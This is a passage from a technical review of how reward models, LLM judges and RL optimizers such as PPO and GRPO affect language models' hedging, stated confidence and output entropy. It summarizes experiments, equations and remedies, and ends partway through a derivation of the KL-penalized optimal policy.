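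Raising the temperature should undo this kind of reversal, but the models Zhou and colleagues tested still used more emphatic phrases than hedges at the maximum temperature. This suggests that sharpening is not the only cause. It does not prove it, because flattening each token's probability distribution does not exactly reverse a change in the probabilities of whole phrases. In the RLHF policy that Kadavath and colleagues tested, a higher temperature largely corrected token confidence. Post-training may therefore affect wording and token confidence through different mechanisms.

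### Does the reward model enlarge the bias?

Zhou and colleagues tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project that had been trained on the same four datasets. They gave it questions such as "What is the capital of X?", each with a response that contained only an opening phrase, without an answer. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

These gaps in reward score cannot be compared directly with the half-percentage-point difference in hedging between chosen and rejected texts. The percentages measure how often a wording occurs, while reward scores are meaningful only as differences between responses to the same prompt. The logistic formula can convert score gaps into choice probabilities. A gap of 5.89 would then mean that plain wording beats hedged wording 99.7% of the time, whereas a 9% preference among raters means about 52%.

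Even after this conversion, the comparison is unfair. The raters judged complete responses, whose content mattered as well as their tone. The reward model scored fragments unlike anything raters normally compare, and "I think it's" followed by nothing is a poor response regardless of the hedge. The probe shows that the reward model was biased in the same direction as the raters, but not how much it enlarged their bias.

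Measuring amplification requires people and reward models to judge the same pairs of responses. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. A language model rewrote each response to strengthen one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and four reward models scored them. On average, the presence of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. People mildly disliked what the reward models favored, so on these pairs the models did more than exaggerate a human taste.

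Jargon is the clearest case of reward models amplifying a small imbalance in their training data. When only one of two training responses contained jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The trained reward models favored jargon so often that they disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the test pairs. But they did not amplify every preference. When only one training response contained a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and the reward models stayed close to human judgments on lists. They also favored flattery about as often as people did.

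Bharadwaj and colleagues tested vagueness, by which they mean many broad claims in place of a few specific ones. Broad claims can still sound confident, so this was not a test of hedging. Their results make it plausible that a reward model could turn a slight dislike of hedges into a strong one, but don't show that this happens.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Bias Substitution* that such errors arise partly because many reward functions fit the same comparisons equally well. A feature that merely accompanies quality can then be indistinguishable from quality. Suppose the hedged answers in a dataset are usually wrong. "Prefer correct answers" and "prefer answers without hedges" then predict nearly the same choices, and a reward model with incomplete knowledge may find the second rule easier to learn. Separating the two rules would require comparisons on which they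 disagree, such as a correct hedged answer beating a wrong unhedged one, rather than more comparisons of the same kind.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried such a remedy by adding training pairs in which the response raters had originally chosen beat one with an exaggerated feature. The reward model's disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, and by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness. The raters were the same and no policy was involved, so the improvement came entirely from how the reward model learned.

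### High scores on identical answers

Stated confidence allows a cleaner test than hedging because an experimenter can change the number without changing any other words. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. They added an instruction to give an answer followed by a confidence score from 0 to 10, then attached random scores to the existing responses, using 7 to 10 for high confidence and 0 to 3 for low. The table shows how ArmoRM, a reward model built for RLHF, ranked the pairs.

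| Responses compared | Higher reward for | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Better and worse, no scores attached | better / worse | 2,737 / 231 |
| Better response with high and low score | high / low | 2,884 / 89 |
| Worse response with high and low score | high / low | 2,598 / 374 |
| Better with low score, worse with high score | better / worse | 1,198 / 1,754 |

ArmoRM's preference for a high confidence score on better responses is appropriate if "better" means more likely to be correct. But it also preferred the high score on 87% of the worse responses (third row), which shows a bias toward high scores.

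This percentage doesn't measure how strong the preference is. A reward model gives each response a fixed reward, so even a tiny constant bonus for high numbers would win every comparison between otherwise identical texts. The last row does indicate strength: ArmoRM ranked the better response first in 92% of pairs with no scores attached, but in only 41% with the scores reversed. For most pairs, the bonus for a high number outweighed the difference in quality.

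The effect was much weaker in Tulu 2 DPO, a policy that can serve as a reward model because its probabilities imply a reward. It preferred the high score in about 59% of comparisons, both for better responses and for worse ones.

None of this shows that people prefer high confidence scores. Leng and colleagues note that reward model training datasets generally lack prompts that ask for confidence scores and responses that include them. If so, raters never judged whether "Confidence: 9" is better than "Confidence: 2", and the reward model must have generalized from something else it learned. It might have linked high numbers with praise, as in "9 out of 10", or low numbers with apologetic and unhelpful replies. It might also have learned a real human dislike of doubt. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because no human judged the same pairs.

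### Correcting the reward under the same optimizer

Leng and colleagues then tested whether correcting the reward would make a policy's stated confidence more accurate. They started with supervised fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and trained them with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used for RLHF.

Their first remedy, PPO-M, gives the reward model extra training before PPO begins. Each chosen response $y_c$ and each rejected response $y_r$ appears with a high score $h$ and a low score $l$, and the reward model $R$ learns to minimize

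$$-\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\bigr)\;-\;\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\bigr).$$

The first term favors high confidence on chosen responses, and the second favors low confidence on rejected ones. No answer key is needed because the labels come from the existing comparisons. Before the correction, the reward model for Llama 3 preferred high confidence scores on 97% of the better RewardBench responses and 94% of the worse ones. After it, those figures fell to 64% and 38%.

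The second remedy, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes how PPO uses its scores. The method removes the confidence score from a response and obtains a reward $\hat r$ for the remaining text. It then compares this with a running average $\bar r$ of earlier rewards and sets

$$r = \hat r + w(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5),$$

where $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 and $w$ is 2. If the average is 1.0 and a response earns 1.5, stating 90% raises its reward to 1.9 and stating 10% lowers it to 1.1. A response that earns 0.5 gets only 0.1 if it claims 90%, but 0.9 if it admits to 10%.

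PPO-C rewards confidence when a response scores above average, but it isn't a proper scoring rule. The adjusted reward is linear in $s$, so a policy maximizes it by stating full confidence whenever the expected score is above average and zero confidence otherwise, never an intermediate value such as 70%. PPO-C also measures success by the reward model's score, which may not match correctness. Rewards for calibration on checked answers avoid that dependence and are covered in *Overconfidence in models trained without raters*.

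In both remedies, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for confidence, while the prompts for ordinary PPO did not. To control for this difference, the researchers ran an ablation that used the modified prompts but kept the uncorrected reward. The table gives the ECE of Llama 3's stated confidence when it reasoned step by step before answering.

| Test questions | Before PPO | Ordinary PPO | Ablation | PPO-M | PPO-C |
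|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | 0.437 | 0.257 | 0.255 | 0.191 | 0.155 |
| SciQ | 0.094 | 0.086 | 0.127 | 0.039 | 0.018 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.193 | 0.177 | 0.265 | 0.156 | 0.117 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.444 | 0.473 | 0.554 | 0.428 | 0.329 |
| Object Counting | 0.455 | 0.365 | 0.337 | 0.286 | 0.253 |
| Professional Knowledge | 0.464 | 0.431 | 0.550 | 0.433 | 0.380 |

The full experiment had 24 such comparisons, covering two models, six datasets and answers with or without step-by-step reasoning. PPO-M and PPO-C both had a lower ECE than the ablation in all 24. In each setting, PPO-M's average ECE over the six datasets was between 0.06 and 0.09 lower than the ablation's. Accuracy stayed about the same, and scores on tests of general conversation did not drop much.

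In the ablation, Llama 3 trained against a reward that favors high confidence scores had an accuracy of 66.3%, an ECE of 0.337 and an AUROC of 0.5 on Object Counting. A model with that accuracy would get exactly this ECE and AUROC by claiming full confidence in every answer. The same pattern appeared on GSM8K without step-by-step reasoning, where accuracy was only 10.5%. The signaling model predicts this uniform tone when nobody checks.

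Comparing PPO-M with the ablation comes close to changing the reward while holding the optimizer fixed. Both runs used the same starting policy, prompts and algorithm, and only the reward model differed. The consistent difference between their results is therefore hard to explain by the optimizer alone.

The match is imperfect because extra training can also change the scale of a reward model's scores. Lamparth and colleagues note that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing the KL coefficient β by that constant. If the corrected reward model produced smaller gaps between responses, PPO-M would also have optimized less strongly for reward. This objection applies less to PPO-C, which kept the original reward model, although PPO-C's adjustment also changes the spread of rewards.

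The results are weaker evidence of where the overconfidence first came from. In Leng and colleagues' main table, ordinary PPO raised ECE in only 11 of the 24 comparisons with the fine-tuned starting model, although they describe it as worsening calibration. Some of the improvements in ECE came from more accurate answers. On GSM8K with reasoning, Llama 3's accuracy rose from 55% to 74% while its average stated confidence apparently stayed near 99%, so the model was already extremely overconfident before it received any reward.

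Correcting the reward also left most of the overconfidence. In the same GSM8K test, PPO-M reduced average confidence from nearly 100% in the ablation to about 96%, but only 77% of the answers were right. The reward model's bias helped keep stated confidence high, but much of the excess came from earlier training. The study measured only stated confidence, so it does not show whether a corrected reward would change token confidence.

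A version for DPO had a similar but less uniform effect. Leng and colleagues added the comparisons of high and low confidence scores to DPO's usual loss and trained an existing Mistral DPO model further. In 10 of 12 cases, the resulting model had a lower ECE than a control trained on the same responses without the scores; both exceptions were on SciQ. The control also improved on the original DPO model in all 12 cases, so extra training on well-separated pairs helped even without confidence scores.

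### Newer reward models and hedged answers

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested hedging in complete answers, which the 2024 probe had not done. They gave five reward models questions from four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Each answer began with either "The answer is…" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A reasonable reward model may score a correct answer higher without the hedge, but it should still score a hedged correct answer above a wrong one. It should also score a wrong answer higher when it is hedged.

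The reward models failed both requirements. When the correct answer was hedged, they preferred it to an unhedged wrong answer 22.6 percentage points less often on average. On multiple-choice math, one of the strongest models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, preferred the hedged correct answer only 26.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong in the same way and only one was hedged, that model preferred the unhedged one in more than 99% of the math pairs.

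The fall was 9.4 points for the OpenAssistant model from the 2024 study and between 22.6 and 30.6 points for the four newer models. The newer models were better at recognizing correct answers, but this had not made them penalize expressed doubt less. Three of the four share a training pipeline, and none has more than 8 billion parameters, so their results may not apply to the private reward models of leading AI companies.

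The reward models seem to penalize hedging even when they don't need tone to judge accuracy. On math questions, the four newer models preferred the unhedged version of a correct answer over 99% of the time, whether or not they could identify that answer as correct. If they had used tone only to guess at accuracy, it should have mattered less when they could already rank the answers.

Fein and colleagues removed most of the penalty without retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal activations over hedged answers and over unhedged ones, took the difference as a "hedging" direction, and subtracted each new activation's component along it before the model computed its score. The average loss from hedging fell to less than 2 points in every model, and the OpenAssistant model scored hedged answers slightly higher. Average accuracy on a general reward-model benchmark stayed at 70.1%, so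 a strong penalty for doubt was evidently not necessary for identifying good responses.

The same study found a milder problem with stated confidence. The researchers labeled each correct option "low", "medium" or "high" confidence and checked whether a reward model preferred higher labels on the questions it could answer. They avoided numbers because some models favored particular points on a numerical scale, which is another reason for caution about the 0-to-10 results. The correlation was 0.35 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and close to zero for the OpenAssistant model. So a reward model can penalize "I'm not entirely sure" almost indiscriminately and still show some tendency to prefer higher confidence labels on questions it can answer.

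A biased reward model doesn't always produce an overconfident policy. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama 3.2 assistant with the same Skywork reward model, which loses 27 points of accuracy when correct answers contain hedges. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each response relative to others sampled for the same prompt. After 600 steps of ordinary training, the assistant's verbalized confidence remained at its starting level across four random seeds.

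This is the strongest evidence here against a simple path from reward bias to overconfidence. One possible explanation, which the experiment did not test, is that the assistant rarely hedged before training, so there would have been few hedges to select against.

Confidence did rise when Lamparth and colleagues penalized length. Responses became shorter as intended, but the assistant also became overconfident and less accurate on open trivia questions, while its multiple-choice accuracy did not change. They interpret this to mean that once length no longer raised the reward, the policy exploited another feature that the reward model scored highly. Part of the effect may be more direct, because words of doubt add length, and under the stronger penalty a ten-token hedge lowered the reward by 0.8. In either case, a developer who corrected the length bias this way would have made the model overconfident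 without changing the raters, the reward model or the optimizer.

### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use language models as raters, so a judge model's preference for confident answers is also a rater incentive. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced a benchmark called EMBER to test for this preference. Each judge was given a question, a reference answer and a response, and had to label the response correct or incorrect. The researchers inserted common hedges or emphatic phrases into the responses without changing their content.

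| Judge | Plain | Emphatic | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

The table shows how often each judge accepted correct responses written by GPT-4. Most judges, though not GPT-4 Turbo, accepted plain responses most often, then emphatic ones, then hedged ones, the same order as in the early preference data. GPT-4o rejected many more correct responses when they contained a hedge, but its acceptance rate fell by only 6.6 points on responses from a second system. None of the judges is newer than 2024, and larger models were usually less affected, so the figures may overstate the problem in current models.

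Hedging could reverse which of two responses a judge preferred. Acting as a judge, Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's original responses to those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo by 58.6% to 41.4%. When the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's responses alone, the judge preferred GPT-3.5 Turbo's by 77.2% to 22.8%. Training a model on such judgments would penalize it for expressing honest doubt.

On the first task, human judges, unlike the model judges, were about as accurate on hedged responses (87.0%) as on plain and emphatic ones (87.3%). Nine people, in groups of three, each assessed 100 responses with access to the reference answer. Raters who know the right answer can evidently set tone aside when judging correctness. Nobody asked them which version they preferred, so they might still find the plain version more pleasant to read. The model judges also had the reference answer, so being unable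 to check responses cannot explain why they marked hedged ones down.

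## How maximizing reward concentrates a model's outputs

If maximizing any reward made a model more confident, correcting a biased reward model would not be enough to prevent overconfidence. Training with automatic graders can test this, because their grades don't depend on tone. Models trained this way still often end up writing nearly the same response every time they get the same prompt, which researchers call entropy collapse.

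### Entropy and expected reward

The entropy of a policy π on a prompt *x* measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over responses:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log \pi(y \mid x).$$

A policy that gives four responses a probability of 25% each has an entropy of 1.39, using natural logarithms. If it gives one of them 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. If it always writes the same response, the entropy is zero.

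A language model has too many possible responses to compute the entropy over all of them, so most papers instead report token entropy, which is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution at each position, averaged over sampled responses. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems with GRPO, and its token entropy fell from about 0.37 to 0.018.

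Both kinds of entropy are imperfect measures of useful variety. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) points out that a model can keep its token entropy high by choosing at random among words that lead to invalid reasoning. Entropy over whole responses mostly reflects variety among invalid responses, because there are far more wrong derivations than right ones.

The usual objective is expected reward, $J = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,r(x,y)$, which has no term for how varied the outputs are. If two responses are both correct and each receives a reward of 1, the policy's expected reward is 1 whether it always produces the first, always produces the second, or chooses between them at random.

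Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, make the stronger claim that, without an explicit entropy bonus, every optimal policy puts all its probability on one correct response. Their proof treats choosing a policy as a linear program, which means maximizing a weighted sum over a region with flat sides and corners. The corners are the policies that always write one response. A standard theorem guarantees that at least one corner is optimal, but it does not exclude other optima. When several corners tie for best, every mixture of them is also optimal, so the coin-tossing policy is a counterexample to the claim.

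The proposition does hold when a single response earns the highest reward. This is roughly the case in RLHF without a KL penalty, since a reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score. If the top responses were otherwise tied, even a tiny bonus for confident wording would determine which one the optimal policy always writes. (*What the KL penalty does to confidence* covers how the penalty changes this optimum.) In automatically graded math, any response with the right final answer earns 1, so a policy can spread its probability among correct responses in any way and still maximize reward. The explanation for the collapse there has to come from the dynamics of training.

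### Why the commoner correct answer pulls ahead

Suppose a policy chooses among a few answers, and each answer $i$ has an adjustable number $z_i$, called its logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities: $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. Write $R_i$ for the reward of answer $i$ and $J$ for the average reward. Raising $z_i$ changes each probability $p_k$ at the rate $p_k(\mathbf{1}[k=i]-p_i)$, where the bracket term is 1 if $k=i$ and 0 otherwise. The slope of the average reward is therefore

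$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = \sum_k R_k\,p_k\,(\mathbf{1}[k=i]-p_i) = p_i\,(R_i - J).$$

The formula $q(1-q)\Delta$ in the section on signaling is the special case with two wordings. Answers with above-average reward become more likely because of the factor $R_i - J$. The factor $p_i$ appears because the policy learns from its own samples, so the answers it gives more often get more updates.

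Suppose we ask a model for a prime number between 10 and 16. It outputs 11 half the time, 13 a fifth of the time, and 15, which is wrong, the rest of the time. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0, the average reward is 0.7.

| Answer | Probability | Reward minus average | Rate of change of logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (correct) | 0.5 | +0.3 | +0.15 |
| 13 (correct) | 0.2 | +0.3 | +0.06 |
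| 15 (wrong) | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.21 |

The logit of 11 rises two and a half times as fast as that of 13, although the grader gives both answers the same reward. If training follows this slope exactly until 99% of answers are correct, the probabilities become 0.90 for 11, 0.09 for 13 and 0.01 for 15. The probability of 13 rises slightly at first, then drops to less than half its starting value.

The feedback weakens as accuracy improves, because $R_i - J$ shrinks for correct answers as $J$ approaches 1. In the example, raising the probability of the answer 11 to 0.97 takes roughly ten times as much training as raising it to 0.90.

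Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same rate and conclude that collapse is inevitable under expected reward, regardless of exploration strategy or regularization. They are right that equal rewards do not keep the rarer answer from losing probability, but their conclusion is too strong. If every answer the policy gave earned the same reward, $R_i - J$ would be zero and the slope would not change any probabilities. An entropy bonus or a KL penalty also adds a term to the slope, which can offset the reward term while several answers still have substantial probability.

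The outcome also depends on the update rule. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an idealized step that maximizes expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy. This step multiplies the probabilities of all equally rewarded responses by the same factor. The odds of 11 against 13 would stay at 2.5 to 1, and at 99% accuracy their probabilities would be 0.71 and 0.28 instead of 0.90 and 0.09. Both rules increase the same expected reward, so the objective alone does not explain why the odds shift toward the more common correct answer. Both calculations also simplify real models, in which responses share parameters and have no separate logits to adjust.

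Sinha and colleagues' correction, inverse probability scaling, divides each answer's reward by its current probability. Each answer's logit then changes at the rate $R_i - p_i\sum_k R_k$, which is 0 for 11, +0.6 for 13 and −0.6 for 15. The policy settles where probabilities are proportional to rewards, so 11 and 13 each end up with probability one half.

The team tested this correction on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, using puzzles with a known set of valid solutions. They estimated each solution's probability from its frequency among the responses sampled for a prompt. Compared with ordinary GRPO, the correction raised the share of valid solutions that the model found from 16% to 44% for causal graphs, from 32% to 90% for three-dimensional structures and from 10% to 61% for logical expressions. The correction preserves variety among correct answers, but when a question has only one, it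 still moves all probability onto that answer and so doesn't preserve doubt about which answer is correct.

### How clipping changes entropy

PPO and GRPO usually make several updates from one batch of sampled responses, and they use clipping to limit how far the policy moves. The algorithm divides each token's current probability by its probability when the policy generated the batch. If the response scored above average, the updates stop pushing the token's probability up once this ratio exceeds $1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is commonly 0.2, and if it scored below average, they stop pushing the probability down once the ratio falls below $1-\varepsilon$.

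The limits are ratios, so they affect rare and common tokens differently. A token with a probability of 1% reaches the upper limit at 1.2%, while one at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching it. The upper limit therefore restrains rare tokens that did well, which lowers entropy. Training stops pushing a 1% token down once it falls below 0.8%, so the lower limit protects rare tokens that did badly, which raises entropy relative to unclipped training.

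In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) proved that these opposite effects arise, with high probability, when one token dominates the distribution at each position. Language models often come close to that condition. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a single token had at least 90% of the probability at 78% of positions before training and at 92% of positions after 360 steps.

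The team also repeated one training update from the same starting state with each limit switched on or off. The upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0015, roughly three times as much as the lower limit raised it. Both changes are tiny, but training repeats them over many updates.

### What happens when rewards are random

Park and colleagues also trained models on random rewards, which cannot favor correct answers, confident wording or anything else. With both limits at 0.2, entropy still fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. Because the rewards were random, this fall is an artifact of the optimization.

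Two controls point to clipping as the cause. When the researchers removed the upper clipping limit and kept the lower one, entropy rose under random rewards. When they started from a model with random weights, whose next-token distribution is nearly uniform, entropy stayed roughly constant. The effect thus depends on the uneven distribution that pretraining produces.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. A standard approximation predicts that random rewards leave entropy unchanged, because the rewards are uncorrelated with the probabilities of responses. They showed that this approximation omits clipping, which pushes the policy toward more deterministic outputs.

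Clipping explains only part of the entropy loss when models train on true rewards. Without the upper clipping limit, Park and colleagues' models still lost entropy under true rewards, although they gained it under random ones. When Jin and colleagues removed clipping altogether, entropy still fell to 0.067, far below its starting value but above the 0.018 reached with standard training.

Lower entropy under random rewards does not prove overconfidence either, since accuracy can change too. Chen, Li and colleagues found that random rewards sometimes improved math scores in several model families, and that lower entropy alone did not explain the gains. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two checkpoints of the same Olmo model on identical responses with identical random rewards. The later checkpoint gained an average of 13.7 percentage points of accuracy,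 and the earlier one gained 2.9. Individual runs varied widely, and one run with a different set of responses raised the later checkpoint's accuracy from 13.5% to 80%. The study did not measure confidence. Anyone who found higher confidence after random-reward training would need to compare it with any accuracy gain before calling the model overconfident.

### Sampling noise and overtraining

Noise in training can also lower entropy, even when it favors no particular answer. Suppose a policy gives two answers 50% probability each, and a noisy update moves it to 60–40 or 40–60 with equal chance. The average probability of each answer is still 50%, but the entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 nats in both cases. Further updates start from the new policy, so entropy tends to keep falling. A policy that drifts all the way to one answer stays there, because it no longer samples the other.

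Huang and colleagues call this variance accumulation. They proved that such updates lower expected entropy under a condition on the shape of the entropy function. In their experiments, entropy fell when they repeatedly trained a model on its own samples with a reward of 1 for every response. The theory predicts that entropy also falls on average with a reward of −1 for every response, through rare but large drops, even though this reward penalizes common responses most often and so might be expected to spread the policy out. They observed such drops when they tried it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, methods that reduce noise in the updates consistently reduced the loss of entropy, while the models reached similar rewards on the training set.

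*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead focuses on when concentration becomes harmful. It uses Pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* samples is correct, which is $1-(1-p)^k$ for a problem the model solves with probability *p*. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated Pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can hardly improve Pass@256 but still concentrates the policy.

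Their Qwen2.5-Math-7B model trained for 20 passes through a set of math problems. After the fifth pass, its success rate on the training problems rose from 69% to 77%, but its validation accuracy stayed at about 72%. On two harder benchmarks, accuracy rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes, and Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Training only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts raised Pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks.

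The paper attributes the concentration to more common correct responses getting more updates, so overtraining explains when the damage occurs better than why. This feedback, clipping and noise can all operate in the same run, but different changes should reduce their effects. Widening the upper clipping limit should help if clipping matters, and making updates less noisy should help if variance accumulation matters. Dividing rewards by probabilities should help most where several correct answers compete. Each intervention has worked in at least one experimental setting, but the experiments do not measure how much of a typical collapse each mechanism causes.

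### What entropy-preserving methods achieved

Many methods try to keep entropy up by changing how much each update counts. According to *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), this works because rewarding common tokens and penalizing rare ones lowers entropy, while doing the opposite tends to raise it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* that the updates that lower entropy consistently outweigh those that raise it. Their method rescales the two groups to balance them.

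Jin and colleagues compared many such methods on the same model. The table shows some of them, with accuracy and Pass@64 averaged over five math benchmarks. Before training, the model's accuracy was 20.4% and its Pass@64 was 68.4%.

| Training method | Token entropy | Accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0% | 72.0% |
| Upper clipping limit raised to 0.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
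| Entropy bonus, active only when entropy is low | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| No updates from below-average responses | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
| No updates from above-average responses | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |

The last two rows support the idea that rewarding successful responses drives the collapse, since those responses consist mostly of tokens the model already favored. Among the other methods, entropy differed by a factor of 30 while accuracy differed by less than two percentage points. A developer could therefore avoid most of the collapse while losing little accuracy. Park and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Removing the upper clipping limit raised average Pass@32 from 53.5% to 58.5% but hardly changed average accuracy.

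Keeping entropy up may also allow longer training. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a higher upper clipping limit, a small KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference model. The model improved by 14.7 percentage points on math and 13.9 on coding. Sampling at a higher temperature only delayed the collapse in entropy. The training data and other settings also changed during training, so these gains do not isolate the effect of entropy.

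### From repetition to overconfidence

A model that repeats itself is not necessarily overconfident. Suppose the answer to a problem is 12, and a model that used to reach 12 by ten different derivations now always uses the same one. Its token entropy has fallen and the probability of its whole response has risen, but its sampling confidence is still 100%.

Suppose the model used to answer 12 in 60% of samples and now answers 12 every time, so its sampling confidence has risen by 40 percentage points. This rise produces overconfidence only if, over many such questions, the model's most common answer is right less often than the new confidence implies.

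A model can have low entropy without high confidence, or high entropy with high confidence. Sinha and colleagues trained a policy to move through a grid toward two equally rewarded endpoints, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. Their corrected method kept reaching both endpoints but used only a few of the paths. A language model that behaved this way would repeat a few derivations but still vary its answers.

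Some loss of entropy is simply a consequence of becoming more accurate. Huang and colleagues split a policy's entropy into the uncertainty about whether a response is correct, the entropy among correct responses and the entropy among wrong ones. If *a* is accuracy and $h(a)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability *a*, then

$$H = h(a) + a\,H_{\text{correct}} + (1-a)\,H_{\text{wrong}}.$$

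In the experiments, wrong responses usually had several times the entropy of correct ones. If, for illustration, wrong responses have an entropy of 8 and correct ones 2, raising accuracy from 40% to 80% cuts total entropy from 6.3 to 3.7, even though the variety within each group stays the same. This added concentration reflects higher accuracy, so it isn't a sign of miscalibration.

Pass@*k* also gives only indirect evidence, because it does not measure whether a model's wrong answers agree. Suppose a model solves each of two problems half the time, and further training makes it always solve one and never the other. Accuracy is still 50%, while Pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. The model has become badly overconfident if it now gives the same wrong answer to the second problem every time, but if its wrong answers vary between samples, its sampling confidence on that problem is appropriately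 low. The overtraining results look like this example on a smaller scale, and Pass@*k* cannot distinguish between these two cases.

Jin and colleagues come closer to measuring overconfidence by comparing the average log probability per token of correct and incorrect responses. GRPO raised both and narrowed the gap between them, so the model's probabilities became less useful for spotting errors. They then varied the weight on an entropy bonus while keeping the correctness reward. A negative weight, which speeds up entropy collapse, made incorrect responses still more probable, while positive weights reduced the effect. The four runs ranked in the same order by overconfidence as by entropy collapse.

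This comparison links the optimizer to token confidence without any raters. The evidence is limited because the researchers tested only one model and did not report ECE or the difference between average confidence and accuracy. Accuracy on math more than doubled during training, so some of the increase in confidence was justified. Ma and colleagues did measure the difference between confidence and accuracy, and *Overconfidence in models trained without raters* covers their results.

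The clearest case of an algorithm damaging calibration involves stated confidence. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to state the probability that switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell. The reward was a proper scoring rule, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.292 with standard GRPO, but 0.040 or less when they used PPO or removed one normalization step from GRPO. Accuracy was 67% or 68% in every case.

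The normalization step divides rewards by their standard deviation among the responses sampled for the same prompt. Suppose an event has a true probability of 80% and the model's sampled forecasts cluster around that value. Raising a forecast by a small amount δ increases its reward by about 1.25δ if the event happens and reduces it by about 5δ if it doesn't. These effects cancel on average, since 0.8 × 1.25 equals 0.2 × 5, so the forecast should stay where it is. But the standard deviation of the rewards is four times as large when the event doesn't happen. Dividing by it makes the gain and the loss equal in size, and the gain occurs four times as often, so training pushes the forecast up.

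The same calculation gives an upward push at any forecast if the event is more likely than not. In a simulation with known probabilities, the models moved to the highest forecast available for such events and to the lowest for the others. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains models to forecast real events, adds that the distortion is not always overconfidence. The normalization can sharpen a forecast, flatten it or move probability between outcomes, depending on how the rewards vary across outcomes.

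Clipping did not bias the forecasts in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments, even with a limit as tight as 0.001 in the simulation. A mechanism that lowers entropy can therefore leave stated confidence unbiased when the reward is a proper scoring rule. For example, a policy that writes "70%" every time has zero entropy but is perfectly calibrated if the events it forecasts happen 70% of the time.

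## What the KL penalty does to confidence

The KL penalty keeps the optimal policy in RLHF from always writing the highest-scoring response. The policy retains some of the reference model's variety, but it can still be far more certain than the raters were. Its certainty depends on the penalty's coefficient β, the size of the reward differences and the reference model's probabilities.

### The optimal policy

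For a prompt $x$, consider the policy

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this definition for the reward and substituting the result into the RLHF objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

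$Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. Training with a KL penalty therefore amounts to fitting the policy to this fixed target.

When we compare two responses, $Z(x)$ cancels:

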